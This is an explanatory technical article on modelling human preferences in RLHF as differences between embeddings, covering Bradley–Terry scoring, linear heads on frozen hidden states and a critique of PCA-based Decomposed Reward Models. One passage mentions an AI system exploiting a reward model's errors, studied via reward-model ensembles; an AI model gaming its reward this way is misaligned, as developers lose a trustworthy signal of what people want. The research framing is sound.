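# Representing human preferences between AI outputs as differences between embeddings

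## Preference comparisons, embeddings and difference vectors

Developers of AI systems learn much of what people want by having them compare outputs. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives an output a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

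Some methods represent these comparisons as vectors. They turn each output into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, an image or a trajectory, such as the recorded movement of a robot. They then subtract the embedding of the rejected output from that of the chosen one to get a difference vector. If the difference vectors from many comparisons point in roughly the same direction, that direction can be treated as a preference direction, and outputs further along it should be the ones people prefer. Researchers have used preference directions to build reward models, to explain what a set of preference data rewards, and to train or steer language models. A related method adds the embedding of a person's written feedback to the embedding of an output. These methods all assume that "better" corresponds to roughly the same movement through the embedding space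 from any starting point. This assumption has to be tested, and whether it holds depends a good deal on where the embeddings come from.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks record only which output was better, so both may be right or both wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct.

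Comparisons are most useful where no correct answer exists. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one of the poems without being able to write a good one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, say that comparisons are practical to collect on a large scale because most users can choose the better of two responses, while asking them to write ideal responses is expensive and demanding.

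A developer could instead ask people to score each output on its own, say on a five-point scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, so the comparisons captured preferences that the ratings did not.

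That extra detail helped the reward models surprisingly little. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, the best model that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7, and the best trained on ratings scored 93.0. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7. Comparisons therefore seem to add something to ratings, but they aren't clearly better evidence.

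The comparisons are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators in the same data was 0.49 for the raw comparisons, and rose to 0.88 only after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. Any model of such data has to predict probabilities, since judges can disagree about the same pair.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to get from noisy choices to scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also serves to rank sports teams. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a person shown prompt x prefers output A to output B is

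P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*. The scores therefore have no natural zero.

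Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula from three assumptions. The first is that every response to a given prompt has a fixed true value. The second is that each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. The third is that the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The derivation treats disagreement between people only as noise around one common score, which is a strong assumption about taste.

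Another difficulty is that preference data are very sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton cite a public leaderboard with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is enough for Bradley–Terry to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. But in a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A thousand responses therefore yield five hundred comparisons, far too few to estimate a thousand separate scores. A table of scores also would not help with a response that nobody had compared yet.

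Statisticians faced the same problem with new sports teams, and addressed it by computing a team's score from features such as its line-up or funding. In 1973, A. Springall worked out the case where the score is a weighted sum of features. In that case, the problem reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two teams' features. For AI outputs, the embedding can supply the features.

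### Embeddings and directions

An embedding model converts a text into a fixed number of coordinates, commonly several hundred to several thousand. A single coordinate rarely has a meaning that people can name. The useful information is in where texts are relative to each other, that is, which texts are close together and which direction leads from one kind of text to another.

The idea that a direction in an embedding space can carry a meaning, now called the linear representation hypothesis, comes from work on single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) describes two later steps.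 In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction for gender and used it to identify and remove gender bias in word embeddings. In 2021 Schramowski and colleagues identified a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early language model from Google. Looking for a direction along which outputs get better is a small extension of this work.

### Why a linear score needs only the difference vector

Write φ(x, y) for the embedding of output y to prompt x, and suppose that the score is a weighted sum of its coordinates:

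r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

Here w is a vector of weights, one per coordinate, and the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. Put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and the two sums merge:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · φ(x, A) − w · φ(x, B)) = σ(w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))).

The two embeddings now appear only through their difference. When A is the chosen output and B the rejected one, this is the difference vector z. The model ranks the pair correctly exactly when w · z is positive, which means the angle between z and w is less than 90 degrees. The direction of w therefore determines every ranking, while its length affects only how confident the predictions are.

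In an invented example with three coordinates, the chosen output has the embedding (2, 5, 1), the rejected output has (2, 3, 2), and the weight vector w is (4, 0.5, −1). The scores are 9.5 and 7.5, and the difference of 2 gives the chosen output a predicted 88% probability of being preferred. The dot product of w and the difference vector (0, 2, −1) is also 2. The first coordinate has the largest weight but does not affect the difference, because both outputs have the same value there.

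Ordinary reward models already have this form. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, a developer takes a language model and adds a single linear layer with weights w. This layer turns the model's internal vector at the last token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that once the network beneath this layer is fixed, such a model represents human preference as one direction in the space of its last hidden layer.

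A reward model represents preference as a single direction by design. Training adjusts the rest of the network as well as the last layer, reshaping the embedding until one direction sorts the training pairs as well as possible. It is still unclear to what extent embeddings trained for other purposes contain a similar direction.

### What subtraction removes and what it keeps

Subtracting one embedding from another removes whatever they share additively. If the embeddings are c + a and c + b, where c is the common part, their difference is a − b. The common part may include the topic, the language and any fixed offset that the embedding model adds to every text. Removing the topic helps the methods that follow, because pairs about tax law can then be compared with pairs about goldfish.

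Appending a separate embedding of the prompt to each response's embedding also doesn't change the ranking under a linear score, because the two copies cancel in the difference. The prompt can affect the ranking only if it changes how the response itself is embedded, so that brevity, for instance, is represented differently after a request for a summary than after a request for an essay.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured how much the prompt matters when predicting preferences from differences between text embeddings. The average AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.717 with embeddings of the responses alone, 0.722 with the prompt included, and 0.726 with explicit interactions between prompt and response. The interaction terms helped more on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, where they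 raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Leaving out the prompt makes little difference elsewhere, perhaps because responses often reveal what it asked for.

Movva and colleagues also tried giving the predictor both embeddings side by side instead of their difference, and it did worse. A likely reason is that the predictor then has to learn from data that swapping the two outputs must reverse the preference, whereas subtraction builds this in.

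The difference vector contains every difference between the two outputs, relevant or not. The more accurate response may also be longer, have a warmer tone and use more bullet points, and the vector combines all of these differences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) illustrate this problem with the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. An observer assumes that small classes and the liberal arts influenced the choice, and does not consider that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, treats every difference in the features as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

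The problem is worse with long embeddings. With 4,096 coordinates and only 1,000 preference pairs, some w will almost always rank every pair correctly, and so will infinitely many others that disagree about new pairs. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence of a real preference direction. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which a method ranks the chosen output higher. Even high accuracy can result from length or style if these also correlate with quality in the held-out pairs.

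### Three kinds of embedding

The methods differ in what they use for φ, and results from one kind of embedding do not automatically carry over to another.

A preference direction is easiest to find in the last hidden layer of a trained reward model, because that layer encodes both the prompt and the response. The model was also trained only to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, so finding a preference direction there confirms that the training worked.

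A language model without any reward training also produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. These models read from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response, which makes it a natural choice for φ. Training shaped this state mainly for predicting text. Developers can use it as a frozen embedding, meaning that they do not train the model further for the task.

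Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tested how much of the preference signal can be recovered from frozen embeddings. They trained lightweight predictors on embeddings from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with reward models made by fine-tuning whole language models. On the "harmless" half of Anthropic's preference data, the lightweight predictors did about as well as the fine-tuned models. On the "helpful" half, they did worse than reward models fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The lightweight predictors were much faster to train, taking 8 to 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with well over an hour on a GPU for fine-tuning Gemma-2B.

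The experiment provides only limited evidence about directions, because it used existing reward models in place of human annotators and because its light predictors, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, can fit nonlinear relationships. The results show that frozen hidden states contain much of the information a reward model needs, but not that this information lies along a single direction.

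General text-embedding models are the least suited to representing preferences. Search engines and similar tools use them to find texts with related meanings, and preference work often gives them only the response, without the prompt. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) takes a participant's statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and reverses its stance by changing a few words. A standard embedding model placed the reversed version closer to the original (a similarity of 0.87) than a statement of the same opinion in different words (0.82). Some direction in the embedding space may still capture stance, but distances in the space as a whole reflect topic and wording.

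These embeddings nonetheless contain considerable information about preferences. Movva and colleagues obtained a score of 0.717 from responses alone, while a reward model they fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.766. The embeddings thus achieved about four fifths of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues had first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because they considered text embeddings unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. The 0.717 therefore applies to matters of taste, tone and values, and would probably be lower if technical questions were included.

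Freire and colleagues had earlier obtained a more striking result on an easier task. They used pairs of short scenarios in which people had judged one more pleasant than the other, for example a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. A single direction in a general text embedding from OpenAI ordered 73.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the full training set. Freire and colleagues chose the direction along which the differences between embeddings varied most, and used labels only to decide which end was pleasant. The task is easier because scenarios like the toothbrush pair differ in a single sentence, so their difference vector contains little besides pleasantness, while two chatbot responses of several paragraphs each differ in far more ways.

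## Fitting one preference direction from difference vectors

The most direct way to use difference vectors is to fit a single preference direction w to all of them. A developer embeds every prompt and response with the same frozen model, computes the difference vector z for each pair, and then fits w using ordinary statistical methods.

The developer sets some pairs aside for testing. Pairs with the same prompt should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise a high score could partly reflect familiarity with the test prompts. On the remaining pairs, the developer finds the w that minimises

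L(w) = E[log(1 + e^(−w · z))] + λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over the training pairs. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when w · z is large and positive. The second term is a penalty on the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength. Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on a further set of validation pairs. The pairs set aside at the start then give the pairwise accuracy.

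If λ is above zero, L has exactly one minimum, so the same embeddings, pairs and λ give the same w. Fine-tuning a whole language model twice on the same pairs isn't guaranteed to give the same weights.

### Why there is no intercept

Ordinary logistic regression also fits a constant b, called the intercept, which would make the predicted probability σ(w · z + b). But swapping the two outputs turns z into −z, and the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1 only if b is zero. Any other value would favour one output because of its position in the subtraction.

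An intercept b would also let the regression fit the data without learning a preference direction. Each z is the chosen output's embedding minus the rejected one's, so every example has the same label, and a large b with w = 0 predicts that label almost perfectly.

Much standard software gives an error when all the data has the same label. The usual fix is to flip the sign of a random half of the vectors and label those as losses, which leaves L unchanged. A less obvious problem is that centring the difference vectors by subtracting their average removes the consistent part of the preference, so the best w becomes zero. Subtracting the average embedding before taking differences is harmless because it cancels.

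### Three estimators and how they are related

The simplest estimate of the preference direction is the mean difference, E[z]. It needs no fitting or choice of λ, but it gives a lot of influence to coordinates where the pairs differ greatly, even if those differences mostly cancel out.

The mean corrected for covariance deals with this. It is Σ⁻¹E[z], where Σ = E[zzᵀ] is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of z varies and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the erratic coordinates and boosts those with a small but steady difference. (Strictly, Σ measures variation around zero, while a covariance matrix measures it around the mean. Both give the same direction whenever the covariance matrix has an inverse.)

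Penalised logistic regression, the procedure above, looks like a different kind of method, but it runs between these two. When t is small, log(1 + e^(−t)) is approximately log 2 − t/2 + t²/8. Putting w · z in place of t and averaging over the pairs gives

L(w) ≈ log 2 − ½ w · E[z] + ⅛ wᵀΣw + λ‖w‖².

At the minimum the gradient is zero:

−½ E[z] + ¼ Σw + 2λw = 0.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives (Σ + 8λI)w = 2E[z], where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

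w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹E[z].

If the penalty is heavy, 8λI is much larger than Σ, and w is approximately E[z]/(4λ), which points along the mean difference. If the penalty is light, 8λI is negligible and w points along the corrected mean. The choice of λ therefore determines how much to rely on the correction.

The approximation requires w · z to be small, which means the predicted probabilities stay fairly close to 50%. Without the approximation, the condition for the minimum is 2λw = E[σ(−w · z) z]. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of condition for their own objective and describe the solution as a weighted mean of difference vectors. Each pair's weight is the predicted probability of ranking it wrongly. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is about one half, which gives the plain mean. As the penalty decreases, the weights fall for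 pairs that w ranks correctly with confidence and rise for pairs it misranks.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, length and tone, and there are four preference pairs. In every pair, the chosen response has a slightly better tone than the rejected one, but the difference in their lengths varies a great deal.

| Difference vector z (length, tone) | Score along the mean, (0.25, 0.2) | Score along the corrected mean, (0, 5) |
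|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.2) | 0.79 | 1 |
| (−2, 0.2) | −0.46 | 1 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.29 | 1 |
| (−1, 0.2) | −0.21 | 1 |

The mean ranks only two of the four pairs correctly. The length differences nearly cancel, but one very long response brings their average to 0.25, slightly more than the average for tone. Individual length differences are much larger than 0.2, so ranking by the mean is in effect ranking by length.

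The entries of Σ are the average squared length difference (3.75), the average squared tone difference (0.04), and the average product of the two differences (0.05). Multiplying the inverse of Σ by the mean gives the corrected mean, (0, 5), which puts no weight on length and ranks all four pairs correctly. Principal component analysis would pick out length from the same four pairs because it finds the direction of greatest variation, not a consistent advantage.

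Penalised logistic regression can give either result. By the formula above, it ranks all four pairs correctly when λ is below about 0.04, three when λ is between 0.04 and 0.09, and two beyond that. With no penalty, there is no finite solution, because some w ranks every pair correctly and making it longer always lowers the loss. The direction of the fitted w still approaches the tone axis as λ shrinks to zero.

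The example makes the correction look better than it is, because it assumes that people cared about tone. A coordinate that is unrelated to the preference, and equally likely to be positive or negative in each pair, has a one in eight chance of having the same sign in all four. An embedding with 4,096 such coordinates would have about 500 that look as reliable as tone does here but would not help predict the preference in a fifth pair.

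Sun and van der Schaar give a formula that quantifies this risk. The Fisher information, a measure of how precisely w can be estimated from the data, is the sum over pairs of p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the predicted probability for that pair. Its inverse approximates the uncertainty in w. The weights are therefore least certain along directions in which the pairs barely differ, which are the directions the correction boosts. In the example, the standard error on the tone weight is almost ten times that on the length weight.

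The same formula can help choose which pairs to label next. Sun and van der Schaar describe work that selects the pairs that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information. This favours pairs that differ in directions the existing data cover poorly. It also favours pairs whose responses are about equally likely to win, since p(1 − p) is nearly zero when one response is almost certain to win.

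### How well the fitted scores predict preferences

Accuracies in this area look low partly because annotators mislabel some pairs. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues work out a case in which the quality of a language model's responses follows a normal distribution and annotators make more mistakes on close calls. Annotators label 67% of pairs correctly in one setting, and 84% in another where the responses vary more or the annotators are more discerning. Test labels contain the same mistakes, so even a scoring function that ranked every pair correctly would agree with only 67% or 84% of them.

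Fine-tuned reward models provide another comparison. Those in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) were 70.2% accurate on HH-RLHF and 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback, another common dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) fine-tuned ten language models on HH-RLHF, and all had AUCs below 0.74 until it added features such as response length and toxicity.

By that standard, a linear score does reasonably well. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model got 66% of HH-RLHF pairs right, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline, so the 70.2% above is probably a fairer comparison. A small frozen model can also do much worse. In *OR Else* (2026), a neural network with about a million parameters on top of a compressed one-billion-parameter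 Llama model reached only 60–61%, even on the 8,000 pairs used to train it.

The most systematic comparison is *Reusing Embeddings*, in which Sun and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%. Lightweight predictors, or heads, on frozen Gemma-2B embeddings beat reward models fine-tuned from GPT-2 in every setting. They also matched or beat reward models fine-tuned from Gemma-2B when there were few labels or many of them were wrong.

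Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found that the advantage of fine-tuning keeps growing with far more data. They compared a nonlinear head on a frozen Gemma-2B with a fine-tuned version of the same model. With 40,000 training examples, the frozen version scored 63.9% and the fine-tuned one 68.8%. With 400,000, the frozen version did not improve, scoring 63.8%, while the fine-tuned one reached 72.1%. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar data. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, the frozen version trained on 40,000 examples scored 68.2% and the fine-tuned one 69.1%.

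Since that head was nonlinear, the shortfall probably comes from freezing the model rather than from restricting the head to be linear. Some of it may also come from reading the wrong layer. Li and colleagues fitted linear heads to frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, and the last layer was never the best. In the four-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 5.8 points higher six layers below the top than at the last layer.

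Fine-tuning still scored higher than a linear head on a better layer. Li and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model both ways on the same 15,000 curated preference pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, the linear head on an intermediate layer scored 57.7%, compared with 68.6% for fine-tuning.

Changing the training pairs helped the frozen head much more. Li and colleagues took captions from the web and paired each with an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. A linear head trained on 15,000 of these pairs scored 68.2%, almost level with the model fine-tuned on curated pairs. Part of that score comes from a category that mostly rewards a particular response length. On the five categories that Li and colleagues considered most informative, the fine-tuned model scored 61.3% and the linear head 58.4%.

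The choice of pairs also affects the direction in ways that overall accuracy may not show. Li and colleagues trained one head on a quarter of the altered captions where an image-matching model could easily detect the alteration, and another on a quarter where detection was hard. The heads scored within a point of each other on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but differed by 6.4 points when judging which of two responses contained a hallucination.

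*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. Without any fine-tuning of the model, the probes averaged 66.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for a reward model made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. Fine-tuning the model first and then fitting the probes gave 68.1%.

The comparison is hard to interpret because these probes had richer training data. They were trained on scores that two stronger language models gave each response for accuracy, clarity and three other qualities. The LoRA model was trained only on which response won, although it had about ten times as many pairs. The result shows that a linear readout of frozen hidden states can be quite accurate, but it doesn't show that fitting w to difference vectors would have worked as well.

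### Linear and nonlinear heads

It is still unclear how much accuracy a linear head loses compared with a nonlinear one on the same embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* tested only nonlinear heads, and the other studies changed the model, the data or the labels along with the head.

Some theory supports nonlinear heads. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted to embeddings recovers the true score, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The main conditions are that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, near-certain preferences are not too common, and training gets close to the best possible fit.

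For embeddings of a realistic size, this guarantee is very weak. In the simplest case, the main term of the error bound is proportional to n^(−β/(β + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of coordinates and β measures how smooth the score is. With 2,048 coordinates and β = 2, the exponent is about −0.001, so a million comparisons shrink this term by little more than 1%. Real networks do far better than this worst case, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

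A linear head has only d weights to estimate, and its expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n once there are many more pairs than coordinates. But it converges to the best linear score, which may differ from the true score however much data there is.

### What frozen embeddings save

Reusing stored embeddings saves a lot of computation, especially in evaluation. One common test generates 500 responses to each prompt, has the reward model pick the best, and checks how good the picks are. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues estimate that running this test for three language models on two datasets takes six million passes through a reward model, or more than 100 GPU hours if the reward model has two billion parameters. With stored embeddings, a small head can score a million responses in about a minute.

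This makes it practical to repeat experiments many times. Sun and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that averaging several reward models makes it harder for the AI system to exploit any one model's errors. They trained and tested 12,000 small models in less than a day on one server without a GPU, and confirmed the finding. The benefit faded when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues also point out that a language model already computes hidden states as it writes, so a head that uses them adds almost no computation. This applies only when the same model writes and embeds the responses. In their experiments, Gemma-2B embedded all the responses, including those written by larger models, which takes an extra pass.

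In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues used the same low-compute setup to test the Bradley–Terry loss itself. They compared it with a classifier that predicts whether a single response was chosen or rejected, using the classifier's log-odds as the score. This approach lacks the built-in symmetry between the two responses, and the topic no longer cancels by subtraction. The classifiers still did better overall across the two datasets and six language models, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

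They also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual method of comparing responses to the same prompt. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which leads to more labelling mistakes, while responses to different prompts tend to differ more. The gains were largest when responses to the same prompt were most alike.

Both results come from simulated annotators, which chose between responses using an existing reward model's scores. A reward model can easily compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax law. People may find this much harder, so the advantage of comparing across prompts could shrink or disappear with human labels.

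## Splitting difference vectors into several directions with principal component analysis

A single preference direction ranks outputs the same way for everyone. If half the annotators like jokes in an answer and the other half dislike them, their choices roughly cancel and the fitted w puts little weight on humour. In February 2025 Luo and colleagues proposed Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) to recover such differences in taste from ordinary preference pairs, without asking annotators what they liked about each response. The method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the difference vectors, uses each component as a separate reward model, and combines these models to suit each new user.

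PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the vectors' covariance matrix, meaning that the matrix stretches or shrinks them without turning them. Each eigenvector's stretch factor, called its eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction.

### How Decomposed Reward Models work

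Luo and colleagues started with about 550,000 preference pairs from several sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They used a frozen model to embed every response together with its prompt, then computed the difference vector z for each pair. In the main experiments, the frozen model was an existing reward model built on Gemma-2B or Llama3-8B, with 2,048 or 4,096 coordinates respectively in its last hidden layer. PCA on the difference vectors gives as many components as there are coordinates. Each component wᵢ defines a score, wᵢ · φ(x, y), so it acts as a reward head.

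PCA does not determine which end of a component is better, since w and −w describe the same axis. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the first 50 components and their negatives, which made 100 heads.

Adapting to a new user takes a few labelled pairs from that user (5 on one benchmark and 15 on the other). Each head's loss Lᵢ is the average of log(1 + e^(−wᵢ · z)) over these pairs, and its weight is

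kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ).

Heads that rank the user's pairs well get more weight. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the heads' scores, Σᵢ kᵢ wᵢ · φ(x, y). Because every head is linear, this is the same as scoring along a single direction, Σᵢ kᵢwᵢ, which can differ between users.

The weighting formula comes from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), in which Lee, Williams and colleagues trained many heads on the same data and reweighted them with a few examples. They added up each head's errors, so the weights concentrate on the best heads as examples accumulate. They counted wrong rankings instead of using the log loss because the log loss worked worse in their tests, and because a single mislabelled pair can give a good head such a large log loss that it loses almost all its weight. Luo and colleagues use the log loss but average it, which limits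 the damage from one bad label but also means that fifty consistent examples give no sharper weights than five.

Having every component in both directions makes it possible to work out what the formula does. Let z̄ be the average difference vector in the user's examples, after the rescaling that Luo and colleagues apply to stop a few large vectors from dominating. The losses of −wᵢ and wᵢ differ by exactly wᵢ · z̄. If the two heads have weights k₋ and k₊, the component's net weight is

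k₊ − k₋ = (k₊ + k₋) tanh(wᵢ · z̄ / 2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is close to a straight line near zero. When the scores are small, k₊ + k₋ is nearly the same for every component, and the net weight is proportional to wᵢ · z̄. The user's direction is then approximately z̄ itself, with everything outside the 50 components removed.

DRM adaptation is close to taking the mean difference over the user's few pairs. PCA determines which 50 dimensions of that mean to keep. When the scores are larger, k₊ + k₋ is lower for components whose scores vary a lot between the user's pairs. This has an effect somewhat like that of the covariance correction.

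### The argument that preference learning resembles PCA

Luo and colleagues justify using PCA by arguing that it is mathematically related to fitting a preference direction. They centre the difference vectors so that E[z] = 0 and maximise

J(w) = E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²,

which is the penalised Bradley–Terry objective with its sign reversed. For small t they approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct, where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. Setting the gradient to zero then gives cΣw = 2λw, or

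Σw = (2λ/c)w.

This is the equation for an eigenvector of Σ, so they conclude that the learned direction aligns with an eigenvector "under certain conditions".

The derivation has two problems. The first is that centring makes the best w zero, so nothing is learned. Because log σ is concave, E[log σ(w · z)] cannot exceed log σ(w · E[z]), which is log σ(0) = −log 2 when the mean is zero. Setting w = 0 reaches that limit and also avoids the penalty.

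The other problem is that c is negative. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4 and c = −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw. The eigenvalues of Σ are variances, so they cannot be negative, and for any λ above zero the only solution is again w = 0.

Luo and colleagues also write the objective with the length of w fixed at 1, which rules out w = 0. But with centred data, this objective is approximately −log 2 − ⅛wᵀΣw, which is highest in the direction of lowest variance. The best direction would therefore be the last principal component, not the first, which the argument is meant to support. Without centring, the small-signal solution from the previous section applies, and it is an eigenvector only if the mean difference vector is also an eigenvector.

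Luo and colleagues call the relationship "approximate rather than exact", because PCA maximises variance without using labels while preference learning optimises a ranking. But the derivation gives no reason to expect even an approximate match, so any case for DRMs has to rest on their experimental results.

### Why PCA is nearly blind to the labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected outputs turns z into −z, and (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. The matrix E[zzᵀ] and its eigenvectors therefore don't depend on which output annotators preferred in each pair.

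Standard PCA software, which Luo and colleagues used with its default settings, subtracts the mean first and so works with E[zzᵀ] − E[z]E[z]ᵀ. The labels affect the second term, but subtracting it only reduces the variance along the mean difference, which is the direction that carries the consistent part of the preference. Reversing every label at once leaves both terms unchanged.

PCA therefore finds how the responses in a dataset differ, whether or not those differences matter to people. The labels affect the result almost entirely through the later weighting and any reward training the embedding model had already received. In the four-pair example, the first component is the length axis, and tone has no variance after centring.

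*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the same weakness in steering vectors, which developers add to a language model's hidden states to change its behaviour. One established method uses the mean of the difference vectors as the steering vector, and another uses their first principal component. In the paper's ideal case, every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean recovers that vector, but centring the difference vectors makes them all zero, so they have no principal component.

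They then compared the methods on seven behaviours, using questions with two possible answers and a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters. The mean difference was more accurate on all seven, by at least 6 points. On corrigibility (accepting correction from people), accuracy was 90% with the mean and 68% with PCA. On refusing requests, it was 90% with the mean and 64% with PCA. In the corrigibility data, the embeddings of the two answers were separated along a direction nearly at right angles to the first component. These tests measured how well a vector changes a model's behaviour, and a vector that does this poorly could still rank outputs well. But the first component's poor separation of the corrigibility answers would harm ranking too.

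PCA also needs outside information to determine a component's sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto the component and flips the component's direction if the positive ones score lower on average. In DRMs, the weighting determines the sign.

### Earlier work on wellbeing

PCA can find a preference direction when the preference is one of the main ways the texts differ. For example, Freire and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI used it to find a direction for pleasantness. Luo and colleagues cite this work as a precedent.

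The scenarios came from ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. In the benchmark's utilitarianism section, a model has to assign a number to each scenario so that more pleasant scenarios get higher numbers. The section has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, 14,000 of them for training. In one pair, someone eats either an apple or a laundry detergent pod. Crowdworkers wrote and ranked the scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US. Other workers then ranked them again and eliminated sets with substantial disagreement.

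Freire and colleagues standardised the embeddings, ran PCA, and fitted a logistic regression to the components. PCA on the differences within pairs gave the 73.7% accuracy mentioned earlier, while PCA on the embeddings of individual scenarios gave at best 68.4% with one component.

The final version, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), however, reports 73.9% accuracy using individual scenarios. It finds that using differences helps only slightly on average, so subtraction was apparently not essential to finding the direction.

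Using more components raised accuracy, to a best of 81.8% with 300. But this is a supervised result, because the regression uses labels to fit 300 weights. The first component was less accurate in some larger DeBERTa models than in smaller ones, which suggests that it does not reliably track pleasantness.

Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the dataset is a form of supervision, because ETHICS was designed to isolate the concept they were looking for. There is less reason to expect the leading component to track what people prefer when the data are ordinary chatbot responses.

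### Results with random heads for comparison

Luo and colleagues tested DRMs on RewardBench and on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test set that Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generated with GPT-4 Turbo in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each RPR prompt comes with two responses and two criteria, and the better response depends on the criterion. For example, one prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response suits a criterion about nutritional and historical facts, and the other suits a criterion about economic impact. By design, models that are not given the criterion score about 0.50 on the whole set. In a small check, human judgements matched 97% of the labels.

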